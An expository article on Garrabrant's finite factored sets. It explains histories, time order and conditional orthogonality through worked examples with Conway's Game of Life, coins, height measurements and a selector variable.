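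In MIRI's transcript, Garrabrant hopes his theory can do for the claim that nobody can really distinguish blue from grue what Pearl's theory did for the saying that correlation does not imply causation. He also suggested to Filan that people who study neural networks may be confused because they treat neurons as the basic variables. He said the neurons could relate to what is actually happening in the network as grueness relates to colour.

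Goodman's emeralds are a harder case than the symbols. Among the symbols, zeros and ones both keep appearing, so an observer can check whether colour varies independently of number. But everyone who has examined an emerald did so before T, when the green emeralds and the grue emeralds are the same stones. Until T has passed, observers have no frequencies for the half of the table that covers emeralds examined after T, so both factorizations fit the data equally well.

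## Order in time, shown with Conway's Game of Life

When number and colour are the factors, Garrabrant's theory places colour earlier in time than grueness, but that example has no time steps to compare this order with. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that changes in numbered steps, so the theory's order can be compared with the order of the steps.

### The rule and the board

The mathematician John Conway devised the game, which became widely known in 1970. Each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead. The starting board therefore determines every later board.

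The grid normally has no edges, which would make the outcome set infinite. In MIRI's transcript of his talk, Garrabrant instead starts from a board whose rows and columns run from −n to n and keeps only the cells whose states follow from it. A cell on the edge has neighbours off the board, so its next state is unknown, and the known part of the board loses a row or column on each side at every step. With n = 4, the board is nine by nine at time 0, seven by seven at time 1, and a single cell at time 4.

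An outcome is a complete run of the game. Each starting board gives exactly one run, so there are 2⁸¹ outcomes when n = 4. The factors are the 81 starting cells, each with the values alive and dead. They form a factorization because choosing a state for every starting cell picks out exactly one run.

### The history of a cell

The state of a cell at time 1 depends on all nine starting cells in the three-by-three square centred on it. If exactly two neighbours are alive, the cell keeps its state, so its own starting state determines the result. If the cell is dead and two of its neighbours are alive, making any one of the other six alive brings it to life. The history of the cell therefore contains nine factors.

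A cell at time 2 depends on nine cells at time 1, each of which depends on a three-by-three square of starting cells. Together, these squares cover a five-by-five square of 25 starting cells. Each further step extends the square by one cell on every side, so a cell at time t depends on at most (2t + 1) × (2t + 1) starting cells.

It is less obvious that all 25 matter at time 2, because a corner of the square can influence the centre only through one cell at time 1. On the following board, the three marked cells are alive, the corner marked "?" can be alive or dead, and all the others are dead:

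| | Column −2 | Column −1 | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | | | | | ? |
| Row 1 | | | ● | | |
| Row 0 | | ● | | ● | |
| Row −1 | | | | | |
| Row −2 | | | | | |

If the corner is dead, the only live cells at time 1 are the centre and the cell above it, so the centre has one live neighbour and dies at time 2. If the corner is alive, the cell in row 1, column 1 also comes alive at time 1, so the centre has two live neighbours and is still alive at time 2. The corner therefore belongs to the history of the centre at time 2.

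At the talk, David Spivak asked how Garrabrant could know the histories in such a large computation. Garrabrant replied that he asks what he would need to know to compute a value, and that he had built "little gadgets" in the game to check that every cell in the square can affect the value. He gives the whole square as the history for every t.

### Orthogonal cells

Two cells at time t are orthogonal if they are more than 2t rows or more than 2t columns apart. Suppose they are in columns a and b, with b − a > 2t. The square for the first cell ends at column a + t, and the square for the second begins at column b − t, which is further to the right. The squares share no starting cells, so the histories are disjoint. For example, at time 1, cells in columns 0 and 3 are orthogonal, but cells in columns 0 and 2 of the same row both depend on starting cells in column 1.

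This proof uses only the upper bound on the histories. The converse, that cells are entangled when they are no more than 2t apart in both directions, also requires the histories to contain every cell in the squares. For cells at different times, the sum of the two times replaces 2t.

Garrabrant's slide shows a red, a blue and a green cell above a starting board. The red cell is orthogonal to the green one, while the histories of the blue and green cells overlap in two starting cells. These positions on the nine-by-nine board give the same pattern:

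| Cell | Row, column | Time | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 0 | 1 | rows −1 to 1, columns −1 to 1 |
| Blue | 0, 0 | 2 | rows −2 to 2, columns −2 to 2 |
| Green | 2, 3 | 1 | rows 1 to 3, columns 2 to 4 |

Here the blue and green histories share the starting cells in column 2, rows 1 and 2. Garrabrant uses this overlap to lead into conditional orthogonality, since blue and green are orthogonal given the states of the two shared cells.

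### Before and strictly before

A variable X is before a variable Y when the history of X is a subset of the history of Y:

h(X) ⊆ h(Y).

X is strictly before Y when the history of Y also contains at least one factor that the history of X lacks. "Before" therefore allows X and Y to have the same history, and Garrabrant calls it "weakly before" in the talk.

The red cell is strictly before the blue cell, because its nine starting cells are among the blue cell's 25. The green cell is not before the blue cell, although it is at time 1 and the blue cell is at time 2, because its history includes starting cells in columns 3 and 4, which are outside the blue cell's history. In general, one cell is strictly before another if it has an earlier time and the two are no more rows or columns apart than the number of steps between them. So a cell that is strictly before another always has an earlier time,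 but many pairs of cells with different times are unranked in this order.

Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones. In relativity, an event's past light cone contains everything that could have affected it without a signal travelling faster than light. If one event comes before another, its past light cone lies inside the other's. Influence in the Game of Life travels at most one cell per step, so the square of starting cells that can affect a given cell grows in a similar way with each step.

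### Order from orthogonality alone

Garrabrant proves that X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X, so the order can be defined without mentioning histories.

Suppose first that X is before Y, and let Z be orthogonal to Y. Then the history h(Z) shares no factor with h(Y). Since h(X) is a subset of h(Y), h(Z) shares no factor with h(X) either, so Z is orthogonal to X.

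Now suppose that X is not before Y. Then some factor b is in h(X) but not in h(Y). The history of b is {b}, so b is orthogonal to Y but not to X, which completes the proof.

Any starting cell in column 4 of the green square can serve as b for the green and blue cells. Such a cell is orthogonal to the blue cell but not to the green one, so green is not before blue.

The test only requires checking one variable. In MIRI's transcript of another version of the talk, Garrabrant explains that the common refinement of all the factors outside h(Y) is the finest variable orthogonal to Y. Every other variable orthogonal to Y is coarser, so if X is orthogonal to the finest one, it is orthogonal to them all. For the blue cell, the finest variable records the 56 starting cells outside the blue cell's square.

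Garrabrant describes time as a "closure property" of orthogonality. A variable X is before Y exactly when X is orthogonal to every variable that is orthogonal to Y. He considers this interpretation natural and thinks it holds beyond factored sets. It also matters for inferring order from data, because observed independences are evidence of orthogonality.

The order also determines histories, since the history of X is the set of factors that are before X. Garrabrant acknowledges that this is circular as a definition, but says it partially justifies the names "history" and "before".

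### Ties and unranked pairs

With two coins, neither the first coin X nor the second coin Y is before the other, because neither history contains the other. The 12 variables with the history {X, Y}, such as "both heads" and V (whether the coins match), are each before the others, but none is strictly before another.

Ties also occur in the Game of Life. The complete starting board and the single cell left at time 4 both have all 81 factors in their histories, so they tie in the order even though they are four time steps apart. The order matches clock time when we compare individual cells, but not when we compare a cell with a whole board.

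The order given by histories can contradict clock time when the rule of change is reversible. Suppose that, at every step, someone turns over the second coin if the first shows tails. After one step, the second coin shows heads exactly when the coins' original sides, X and Y, matched, so its side at time 1 has the history {X, Y}. After another step it is back to its original side, with the history {Y}. The second coin's side at time 2 is therefore strictly before its side at time 1. This doesn't happen with single cells in the Game of Life because their histories grow with each step.

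In a related comment on MIRI's June 2021 post of these definitions, Chris van Merwijk considered a physical law that works equally well forwards and backwards, with factors that come from the state of the world at clock time 0. What happens at a place at clock time 2 depends on a larger region of that state than what happens there at clock time 1, so it is later in Garrabrant's sense. For the same reason, what happens there at clock time −2 is later than what happens at clock time −1. Time in Garrabrant's sense therefore runs away from clock time 0 in both directions. Van Merwijk thought this captured the symmetry of the law naturally, but he was less sure what to make of comparisons across clock time 0, where an event at clock time 1 is earlier in Garrabrant's sense than an event at clock time −2.

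### Summaries and the things they summarise

A coarser variable's history is a subset of the finer variable's history, so a summary is never strictly later than the detail it summarises. With two coins, the first coin is strictly before the complete outcome. "Both heads" is neither strictly before nor strictly after the complete outcome, because they have the same history.

This is odd when someone makes the summary afterwards. Suppose a machine reads both coins and then lights a lamp if the first shows heads. The lamp has the history {X} and the machine's input has the history {X, Y}, so the lamp is strictly before the input that controls it. Van Merwijk pointed out that the output of any computer that calculates a function likewise counts as no later than its input. He was inclined to call this "a feature not a bug", and noted that it seems to disappear if the outcome set includes cases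 in which the computer does not do the calculation.

The lamp shows why. If a third factor, a fault independent of the coins, can reverse the lamp, the lamp's history becomes {X, fault}. The first coin is then strictly before the lamp, as we would expect, and neither the lamp nor the complete input is before the other. With a perfect machine, "the lamp is on" and "the first coin shows heads" are the same partition, so they cannot have different places in any order on partitions. Anyone who thinks the lamp and the coin are different variables, even when they always agree, will reject this result. Garrabrant accepts it because he thinks variables are nothing more than their information content.

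### Garrabrant's defence of "time"

Problems in decision theory led Garrabrant to finite factored sets, and they are also why he wanted summaries to come early. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects a person to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. In MIRI's *Saving Time*, he says he wants an abstract model of the person's action to come before the boxes are filled, although the action itself comes afterwards.

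In the podcast interview, Filan asked what detail the prediction would leave out if the predictor were always right. Garrabrant answered that the prediction and the choice would then be a single variable, which affects both how the boxes are filled and what the person does. He said this variable sits at one point in "logical time", and the problem only seems to contain a loop because logical time and physical time go in different directions. He sees more need for separate levels of detail when the person can also simulate the predictor, since nobody can completely simulate themselves within their own reasoning.

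Filan also objected that predictions can be wrong, in which case they are not functions of what actually happens. Garrabrant agreed. A noisy prediction is like the faulty lamp, and its place in the order is not guaranteed. But he said a simplified model can still treat two things as exactly related, such as two calculators doing the same sum, even though either could break.

Garrabrant and Filan also discussed whether factors are "initial". Only constants are strictly before a factor, and Garrabrant said that factors feel as if they came first. Filan preferred the word "primitive", and Garrabrant compared factors to prime numbers, whose only divisors are 1 and themselves. That comparison doesn't involve time. During the other version of the talk, John Wentworth gave a reading of "X before Y" that doesn't involve time either, namely that Y depends on every random bit that X depends on. This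 reading fits the lamp and the reversible coins as well as the Game of Life. "Time" in the everyday sense fits only when the factors describe the start of a process and later events depend on more and more of them.

Garrabrant does not expect a single order to serve every purpose. He told Filan that conditioning a factored set on some fact gives a new order, which may disagree with the old one. When someone plans a meal, he said, the fact that they are going to eat seems to cause the drive to the shop, though the drive physically comes first. He vaguely hopes, as he put it, that these disagreements between different kinds of time could help define what an agent is.

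## History after conditioning, shown with two coins known to match

Suppose someone tosses two coins and tells us only that they match. With 0 for tails and 1 for heads, the outcome is in the event E = {00, 11}. The factors are the first coin X and the second coin Y, and the variable V records whether the coins match.

X and Y are orthogonal on the full set of four outcomes, because each coin's history contains only that coin. Once we know that the coins match (the event E), we can infer either coin from the other. A useful definition of history on an event should therefore make the coins entangled on E.

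### Variables on an event

A subpartition of S is a partition of a subset of S, which Garrabrant calls its domain. We can think of it as a variable that has no value outside its domain. Restricting a variable X to an event E gives the subpartition X|E, whose domain is E. To find it, we remove the outcomes outside E from every part of X and discard any empty parts.

X has the parts {00, 01} and {10, 11}, so X|E has the parts {00} and {11}. Y|E is the same subpartition. V|E has only one part, E, because the coins match throughout E.

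### The missing smallest set

The history of X on E can't be defined as the smallest set of factors whose values determine X there, because no smallest set exists. {X} determines the first coin, and so does {Y}, because the two coins match on E. A smallest set would have to be contained in both, so it would be empty. But the empty set doesn't determine X, since the first coin can still be 0 or 1.

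The proof that a smallest set exists for the full outcome set S mixes two outcomes in two steps, which works because every mixture of outcomes in S is also in S. But a mixture of two outcomes in E can fall outside E. For example, taking the first coin from 00 and the second from 11 gives 01, where the coins don't match.

Garrabrant's repair is to require that this never happens. A set C of factors satisfies the rectangle condition on E when χ_C(s, t) is in E for all s and t in E, where χ_C(s, t) takes the values of the factors in C from s and the other values from t. The name comes from Mayer, and a grid shows why it fits. Give each combination of values of the factors in C a row, and each combination of the other factors' values a column. E satisfies the condition when it contains every cell in which one of its rows meets one of its columns, so that E forms a rectangle once we reorder the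 rows and columns. For C = {X}, the event {00, 11} occupies both rows and both columns but only two of the four cells:

| | Y: 0 | Y: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X: 0 | in E | |
| X: 1 | | in E |

Garrabrant and colleagues write the condition as E = E_C × E_R, where E_C is the set of value combinations that the factors in C take on E, and E_R is the corresponding set for the remaining factors. When this holds, they say that C "disintegrates" E. Since E is always contained in the product, the condition holds exactly when the number of combinations in E_C times the number in E_R equals the number of outcomes in E. For {X} on {00, 11}, the counts multiply to 2 × 2 = 4, but E has only two outcomes, so {X} fails the condition.

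A set of factors passes exactly when its complement does, because both give the same product. The empty set and the set of all factors always pass.

### Generation and history on an event

C generates X on E when the values of the factors in C determine X on E and C satisfies the rectangle condition on E. Equivalently, for all s and t in E, χ_C(s, t) is in E and has the same value of X as s. If E is the whole outcome set, χ_C(s, t) is always in E, so this is the same as the definition of generation without conditioning.

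The two-step proof also works on an event E, because each mixture stays in E and keeps the same value of X. So if C and D both generate X on E, C ∩ D does too, and the intersection of all the generating sets is the smallest generating set. This smallest set is the history of X on E, written h(X|E).

For the first coin on {00, 11}, there are four candidates:

| Factors | Do they fix the first coin? | Rectangle condition |
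|---|---|---|
| none | no | satisfied |
| X | yes | not satisfied |
| Y | yes | not satisfied |
| X and Y | yes | satisfied |

Only {X, Y} satisfies both conditions, so h(X|E) = {X, Y}. Likewise, h(Y|E) = {X, Y}, so the coins are entangled on E. In his slides, Garrabrant notes that without the second condition, conditional history "would not even be well defined".

Conditioning on E reverses the order of the first coin and V. On all outcomes, the first coin is strictly before V, because its history, {X}, is a proper subset of V's history, {X, Y}. On E, V is constant, so its history is empty and V is strictly before the first coin. Garrabrant defines the order for all subpartitions, including pairs with different domains, but he writes that it is unclear whether comparing such pairs is philosophically meaningful.

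### Other things we might learn about the coins

Suppose instead that we learn that at least one coin shows tails, so the event is {00, 01, 10}. The obvious definition now gives a smallest set for each coin, {X} for the first and {Y} for the second. These sets don't overlap, so the coins would count as orthogonal even though they are dependent. If the coins are fair, each shows heads with probability 1/3 on this event, so independence would require two heads to have probability 1/9, but two heads cannot occur. The rectangle condition rules out these sets, because taking the first coin from 10 and the second from 01 gives 11, which is outside the event. Each coin's history is therefore {X, Y} again. So the condition ensures that a smallest set exists, and it also prevents wrong answers when one would exist without it.

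If we learn that the first coin shows tails, the event is {00, 01}. Mixing these outcomes always gives an outcome in the event, since the first coin is 0 in both. X is now constant, so its history is empty, while the history of Y is still {Y}, so the coins remain orthogonal. The history of V shrinks from {X, Y} to {Y}, because whether the coins match now depends only on the second coin.

| Event | History of X | History of Y | History of V |
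|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes | X | Y | X, Y |
| {00, 11} | X, Y | X, Y | none |
| {00, 01, 10} | X, Y | X, Y | X, Y |
| {00, 01} | none | Y | Y |

Two coins have 15 non-empty events. Nine are rectangles: the four single outcomes, the two rows, the two columns and the whole grid. The coins are orthogonal given any of these nine and entangled given any of the other six, which are the two diagonals and the four events with three outcomes.

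Conditioning can thus make a history grow or shrink, but a variable's history never grows when we only rule out some of that variable's own values. Suppose C generates V, and we discard some of V's parts completely. Mixing two of the remaining outcomes along C gives an outcome with the same value of V as the first, so it is in a part that we kept. C therefore still generates V. Learning that the coins match removes one of V's two parts and leaves the other whole, but it cuts both parts of X in half, which is why the history of X could grow.

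### Adding a factor can destroy generation

If a set of factors generates a variable on the full outcome set, it still does so when we add more factors, but this can fail on an event. Take three coins and suppose that coins 2 and 3 match, which leaves the outcomes {000, 011, 100, 111}.

The set {1} generates coin 1 on this event. It fixes coin 1's value, and when we take coin 1 from one outcome and coins 2 and 3 from another, coins 2 and 3 still match because they come from the same outcome. The set {1, 2} also fixes coin 1 but doesn't generate it, because taking coins 1 and 2 from 000 and coin 3 from 011 gives 001, in which coins 2 and 3 differ. Adding coin 3 gives {1, 2, 3}, which generates coin 1 because it contains all the factors.

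The failure comes from separating two factors that the event links. Garrabrant proves that the union of two generating sets is also a generating set. If C and D both generate a variable on E, mixing s with t along D gives an element of E, and mixing s with that element along C also gives an element of E. This last element has the values of s on C ∪ D and those of t elsewhere. The set {1, 2} is not the union of any sets that generate coin 1, because the only generating sets are {1} and {1, 2, 3}.

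### Finding a history with blocks

If we searched every set of factors to find each variable's history, we would repeat much of the same work. The rectangle condition depends only on the event, so we can deal with it once. Garrabrant proves that the smallest non-empty sets of factors that satisfy it on a non-empty event partition the set of all factors. We can use these sets as blocks to build histories, although he introduces them to factor polynomials into irreducible parts in his proof of the fundamental theorem.

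Every factor belongs to exactly one block. Given a factor b, let K be the intersection of all the sets that contain b and satisfy the condition. K also satisfies the condition. Suppose a smaller non-empty subset D of K did too. If D contained b, it would be one of the sets we intersected, so K could not be larger than D. If D did not contain b, the factors outside D would satisfy the condition, and so would the factors of K outside D. That smaller set contains b, so the first case rules it out. K is therefore a block containing b. Two different blocks cannot overlap, because their overlap would satisfy the condition and be smaller than at least one of them.

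It follows that any set satisfying the rectangle condition is a union of blocks. We can now find the history of X on E as follows:

1. Find the blocks of E.
2. For each block, check whether E contains two outcomes that differ only on that block but have different values of X. If so, X depends on the block.
3. Take the union of the blocks on which X depends.

Every generating set must include these blocks. If it left one out, two outcomes could agree on all the chosen factors and still have different values of X. These blocks are also enough, because we can start from any outcome in E and replace its values on the other blocks, one block at a time, with those of another outcome in E. Each step stays in E and leaves X unchanged.

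Take four coins and suppose that the first two are not both heads and the last two match. There are three possibilities for the first pair and two for the second, so E has six outcomes. The counting test gives:

| Set | Combinations in the set | Combinations of the other coins | Product | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 4 | 8 | no |
| {3} | 2 | 6 | 12 | no |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 2 | 6 | yes |
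| {1, 3} | 4 | 4 | 16 | no |

Coin 2 gives the same counts as coin 1, and coin 4 gives the same counts as coin 3, so the blocks are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Coin 1 depends only on the first block, so its history on E is {1, 2}. Whether coins 1 and 3 match depends on both blocks, so its history contains all four coins. Whether coins 3 and 4 match is constant on E, so its history is empty.

Checking pairs of factors is not enough to find the blocks. Suppose that three coins show an even number of heads, so E = {000, 011, 101, 110}. Any two of the coins can show all four combinations. But {1} fails the counting test, because coin 1 has 2 possible values and the other two coins have 4 combinations, and 2 × 4 = 8, while E has only four outcomes. {2} and {3} fail for the same reason, and so do their complements, the pairs. The only block is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and each coin's history on E contains all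 three coins. If the coins are fair, any two of them are independent given E, but this depends on the probabilities. If each coin lands heads with probability 1/3, then given E each shows heads with probability 2/7, and any two both show heads with probability 1/7, instead of the 4/49 that independence would require.

No one seems to have published an algorithm or code for computing conditional histories. A program could follow these steps directly, using the counting test to find the blocks. This would be slow for a large factored set, because n factors have 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 factors. Testing a subset also gives the answer for the set of remaining factors, but that only halves the work.

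### The complaint about the second condition

After Garrabrant presented the definition in May 2021, readers on LessWrong complained that it was confusing. One found the first condition intuitive, since it lets us drop factors whose values we can infer from the event. This reader also understood why some histories have to grow, because conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent, but didn't see how the rectangle condition makes them grow when it mentions only the event and not the variable.

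Mayer's explanation is that the rectangle condition holds exactly when the chosen factors stay independent of the rest after conditioning on the event. To see this, take a probability distribution that makes the factors independent and gives every outcome a positive probability. If E is the rectangle E_C × E_R, then for an outcome in E with values c on C and r on the remaining factors,

P(c and r | E) = [P(c) / P(E_C)] × [P(r) / P(E_R)].

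The first term depends only on the factors in C and the second only on the others, so the two groups are independent given E. Conversely, suppose they are independent given E, and take s and t in E. The values of s on C have positive probability given E, and so do the values of t on the other factors. By independence, the mixed outcome that combines them also has positive probability given E, so it must be in E.

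The second condition does not need to mention the variable because it requires only that the event not tie any factor we choose to one we leave out. The variable matters in the first condition, which determines the factors we need. If we need coin 1 and the event ties it to coin 2, we have to include coin 2 as well.

The reader also noticed that the definition doesn't just add the event's history to the variable's. With the four coins, that would wrongly include coins 3 and 4, because whether the outcome is in E depends on all four coins. Coin 1's history on E is only {1, 2}, because the match between coins 3 and 4 has no bearing on coin 1.

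The equivalence between rectangles and independence holds for finite factored sets. Mayer gives a counterexample to it in his general theory, which allows infinitely many outcomes.

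## Orthogonality given a variable, shown with one height measured twice

Each value of a variable is an event, so we can use histories on events to say when two variables are orthogonal given a third. In a 2021 example by Daniel Filan, Bob and Charlie both measure Alice's height, using instruments with separate errors. To keep the outcome set small, suppose that Alice is either 170 or 171 centimetres tall and that each error is −1, 0 or 1. The three factors are the height, Bob's error and Charlie's error, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 outcomes. Each person's reading is the height plus their error, so it lies between 169 and 172.

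The readings can't be factors alongside the height, because not every combination is possible. Two possible heights and four possible values for each reading would give 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, but 14 of them can't occur, such as those with a height of 170 and a reading of 172. We could still label each outcome by the height and the two readings, but the other two factors would then be the differences between each reading and the height, which are the errors.

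### The readings given the height

The history of Bob's reading is {height, Bob's error}, and the history of Charlie's is {height, Charlie's error}. Both contain the height, so the readings are entangled. For example, if Bob reads 169, Alice must be 170 centimetres tall, so Charlie can't read 172.

Suppose we learn that Alice is 170 centimetres tall. Nine outcomes remain, one for each pair of errors. Mixing any two of them gives one of the nine, so every set of factors satisfies the rectangle condition. Bob's reading is now 170 plus his error, so its history is {Bob's error}, and likewise the history of Charlie's reading is {Charlie's error}. These histories have no factor in common, and the same is true if Alice is 171 centimetres tall. The readings are therefore orthogonal given the height.

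In general, X and Y are orthogonal given Z when, for every value z of Z, their histories on that event share no factor:

h(X|z) ∩ h(Y|z) = ∅ for every value z of Z.

Garrabrant writes this as X ⊥ Y | Z and calls it conditional orthogonality. Garrabrant and colleagues call the same condition "structural independence". If Z is the trivial partition, whose only value is the whole outcome set, the condition reduces to ordinary orthogonality.

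The two readings are orthogonal given the height only if their errors are separate. If Bob and Charlie used the same badly printed tape measure, we would need a fourth factor for the tape's error. Both readings would depend on that factor even after we learned the height, so they would be entangled given the height.

Learning more can make the readings entangled again. Suppose we learn Alice's height and whether the two readings agree. If she is 170 centimetres tall and the readings agree, the errors must be equal. Each reading's history then contains both errors, just as each coin's history contains both coins when we know the coins match.

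### The height given Bob's reading

Are the height and Charlie's reading orthogonal given Bob's reading? Bob's reading has four values, and we have to check each of them:

| Bob's reading | Possible heights and errors for Bob | History of the height | History of Charlie's reading | Orthogonal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 169 | 170 with −1 | none | Charlie's error | yes |
| 170 | 170 with 0, or 171 with −1 | height, Bob's error | all three factors | no |
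| 171 | 170 with 1, or 171 with 0 | height, Bob's error | all three factors | no |
| 172 | 171 with 1 | none | Charlie's error | yes |

If Bob reads 169, the height must be 170. It is constant on this event, so its history is empty and it is orthogonal to Charlie's reading.

If Bob reads 170, the height could be either value, and Bob's error depends on which one it is. Combining a height of 170 from one outcome with an error of −1 from another gives a reading of 169, which is outside the event, so the height's history must also include Bob's error. Charlie's reading depends on the height and on Charlie's error, so its history contains all three factors and overlaps with the height's.

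One such value is enough to make the height and Charlie's reading not orthogonal given Bob's reading. This is also reflected in the probabilities. If both heights are equally likely and so are the three values of each error, then after Bob reads 170, Alice is 170 centimetres tall with probability 1/2 and Charlie reads 172 with probability 1/6. If these events were independent, both would happen with probability 1/12, but they can't happen together.

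Charlie's error, unlike Charlie's reading, is orthogonal to the height given Bob's reading. For each of the four values of Bob's reading, the error's history is {Charlie's error}, and the height's history does not contain that factor.

This difference matters when we ask what would have happened if Bob had read 171 instead of 170. If Alice had been taller, Charlie's reading would also have been higher, but if Bob's error had been larger instead, Charlie's reading would have been the same. Garrabrant calls a variable X "counterfactable relative to" a variable W when the common refinement of the factors in X's history is orthogonal to W given X. If we only care about W, we can then change the value of X without worrying about which factors in its history to change. Bob's reading is counterfactable relative to Charlie's error, but not relative to Charlie's reading.

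### A selector

In the height example, each reading has the same history for both heights, but a history can also change with the value of the given variable. Let S, C₁ and C₂ be coins that show 0 or 1 (S is not the outcome set here). The variable W equals C₁ if S = 0 and C₂ if S = 1, while W′ equals C₂ if S = 0 and C₁ if S = 1.

Without conditioning, W depends on all three coins. Turning over C₁ changes W when S = 0, turning over C₂ changes it when S = 1, and turning over S changes it when C₁ and C₂ differ. The same is true of W′, so the two variables have the same history. Once we know S, each depends on only one coin:

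| What we know | History of W | History of W′ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | S, C₁, C₂ | S, C₁, C₂ |
| S = 0 | C₁ | C₂ |
| S = 1 | C₂ | C₁ |

The histories don't overlap for either value of S, so W and W′ are orthogonal given S.

To see what this means for probabilities, let C₁ show 1 with probability p, C₂ with probability q and S with probability s. W and W′ both show 1 exactly when C₁ and C₂ do, which has probability pq whatever S shows. Given S, one of them shows 1 with probability p and the other with probability q, so they are independent. But without conditioning on S,

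P(W = 1) P(W′ = 1) = pq + s(1 − s)(p − q)².

The extra term is zero only if C₁ and C₂ have the same probability of showing 1 or the result of S is certain. Otherwise W and W′ are dependent, because the value of W is evidence about which coin it copies. With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and s = 0.5, W and W′ each equal 1 half the time, but both equal 1 only 9% of the time, instead of the 25% they would if they were independent.

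The selector also shows why we have to compare histories one value of S at a time. If we collected all the factors that W depends on for at least one value of S, we would get {C₁, C₂}, the same set as for W′. Comparing these unions would wrongly make W and W′ entangled given S. A commenter in the AI Alignment Forum discussion *For Example 2 / Prop 35, would this model also work?* notes that "the history of X given Y" is not well defined, because there is only a history for each value of Y. The commenter adds that one could take the union of these histories, but the definition of orthogonality wouldn't use it.

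Mayer instead combines the separate histories into a function that assigns a set of factors to each outcome. For W given S, this function assigns {C₁} to the four outcomes with S = 0 and {C₂} to the other four. Two variables are orthogonal given S if their functions never assign overlapping sets to the same outcome. This definition also works when Z has infinitely many values that each have probability zero, except that the sets then only have to be disjoint with probability 1.

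Computer scientists had already studied independence that depends on a particular value. The 1996 paper *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues 2013) points out that d-separation can only find independences that hold for every value of the variables we condition on. The paper defines a context as a choice of values for some variables, and calls an arrow "vacuous" in a context if the parent makes no difference to the child's probabilities there. Its method deletes the arrows that are vacuous in a given context and then applies d-separation to the remaining graph.

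In a graph of the selector, C₁ and C₂ each have arrows into both W and W′, so d-separation alone doesn't show that W and W′ are independent given S. When S = 0, the arrows from C₂ to W and from C₁ to W′ have no effect. Deleting them leaves W and W′ each with its own coin, and d-separation then shows the independence. When S = 1, the other two arrows have no effect and can be deleted instead. Applying d-separation to the reduced graph for each value of S therefore gives the same answer as the histories.

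The height and Charlie's reading are independent when Bob reads 169. This follows from their histories, because a reading of 169 leaves only one possible height. The method of Boutilier and colleagues doesn't detect the independence. It decides whether the arrow from the height to Charlie's reading is vacuous by using only the values that the context assigns to the parents of Charlie's reading. Bob's reading isn't one of those parents, so the arrow stays.

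### Variables that are orthogonal to themselves

On the full outcome set, only a constant is orthogonal to itself. Other variables can be orthogonal to themselves once we condition on something. By Garrabrant's Proposition 25, X is orthogonal to itself given Y if and only if Y fixes X.

Suppose first that X is orthogonal to itself given Y. Then for every value y of Y, the history of X on y shares no factor with itself, so it is empty. As on the full outcome set, only a constant has an empty history, so X is constant on y. Since this holds for every y, Y determines X.

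Now suppose Y fixes X. Then X is constant on each value y of Y, so its history given y is empty and therefore disjoint from itself, which completes the proof.

For example, Bob's error is orthogonal to itself given both the height and his reading, because the error is the reading minus the height. It is not orthogonal to itself given his reading alone. If the reading is 169, the error must be −1, but if the reading is 170, the error could be −1 or 0.

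The same rule holds for probabilities, apart from events of probability zero. If we put X in place of both variables in the equation for conditional independence, it becomes

P(x and y)² = P(x and y) P(y).

So P(x and y) is either 0 or P(y). Whenever y has positive probability, it either rules out x or makes it certain.

### How this expresses determinism

By Proposition 25, "Y fixes X" is a statement about orthogonality, so a complete list of which variables are orthogonal given which others also shows which variables are functions of others. Garrabrant uses statements of this kind to infer order in time. In one of his examples, X is the first of two bits, Y is the second, and V is whether they are equal. He assumes that X and V are orthogonal and that V is not orthogonal to itself. The second assumption rules out models in which V never varies, and he needs it to conclude that X is strictly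 before Y.

If Y fixes X, then X is also orthogonal to every other variable given Y, because X's history on each value of Y is empty. Causal graphs have trouble representing these independences. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with one factor, a number that can be 0, 1 or 2. The first variable is the number itself, and the second is whether it is above zero. The second variable is orthogonal to itself given the first. But no graph with a node for each variable can show this, because the path from a node to itself has no arrows, and only conditioning on that node could block it.

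In this example, Garrabrant and colleagues write the history of the number given "is it above zero?" as the set containing the single factor, whatever the answer. That is correct when the answer is yes, since the number could then be 1 or 2. When the answer is no, the number must be 0, so its history is empty. Their conclusion still holds, because the nonempty history for "yes" is enough to show that the number is not orthogonal to itself given the answer.

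Someone could object that d-separation was only meant for different nodes, so it is unfair to ask whether it separates a node from itself. Another of their examples avoids this objection. It has a list of numbers, their average, and a third variable Z, which is the average plus independent noise. Take two bits as the numbers and a third bit as the noise, with all three as factors:

- Given the average, the two bits are orthogonal to Z. If the average is 1/2, the bits are 01 or 10, and their history contains both bits but not the noise. Z is now 1/2 plus the noise, so its history contains only the noise. If the average is 0 or 1, the bits are constant and their history is empty.
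- Given the two bits, the average is orthogonal to Z, because the bits fix the average.

No graph with nodes for the pair of bits, the average and Z can show both independences. Z depends on the bits, so an arrow must join it to at least one of the other nodes, and nothing can block that arrow, as with the die's parity and the lamp. If the arrow joins Z to the pair, the graph can't show that the two are independent given the average, and if it joins Z to the average, the graph can't show that those two are independent given the pair.

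Garrabrant suggests that conditional orthogonality could also help define when a simple variable Y is a good abstraction of a complicated variable X. Given Y, X should be orthogonal to everything an agent cares about, so that the agent loses nothing by thinking about Y instead of X. He calls this "very vague and rough", but the two bits illustrate it. Their average is a good abstraction of them for someone who cares only about Z, but not for someone who cares about the first bit, because an average of 1/2 doesn't settle what the first bit is.

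## The axioms of conditional orthogonality, shown with an encrypted message

We can always find out whether two variables are orthogonal given a third by working out their histories. Sometimes we can also infer the answer from other cases of orthogonality, using general rules. For example, Charlie's error is orthogonal to the pair made up of Alice's height and Bob's error, so it must be orthogonal to each of them separately. Statisticians had already listed rules like this for conditional independence. Garrabrant proves that conditional orthogonality satisfies the same rules and one more, which conditional independence doesn't always satisfy, as a simple cipher shows.

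### A one-bit cipher

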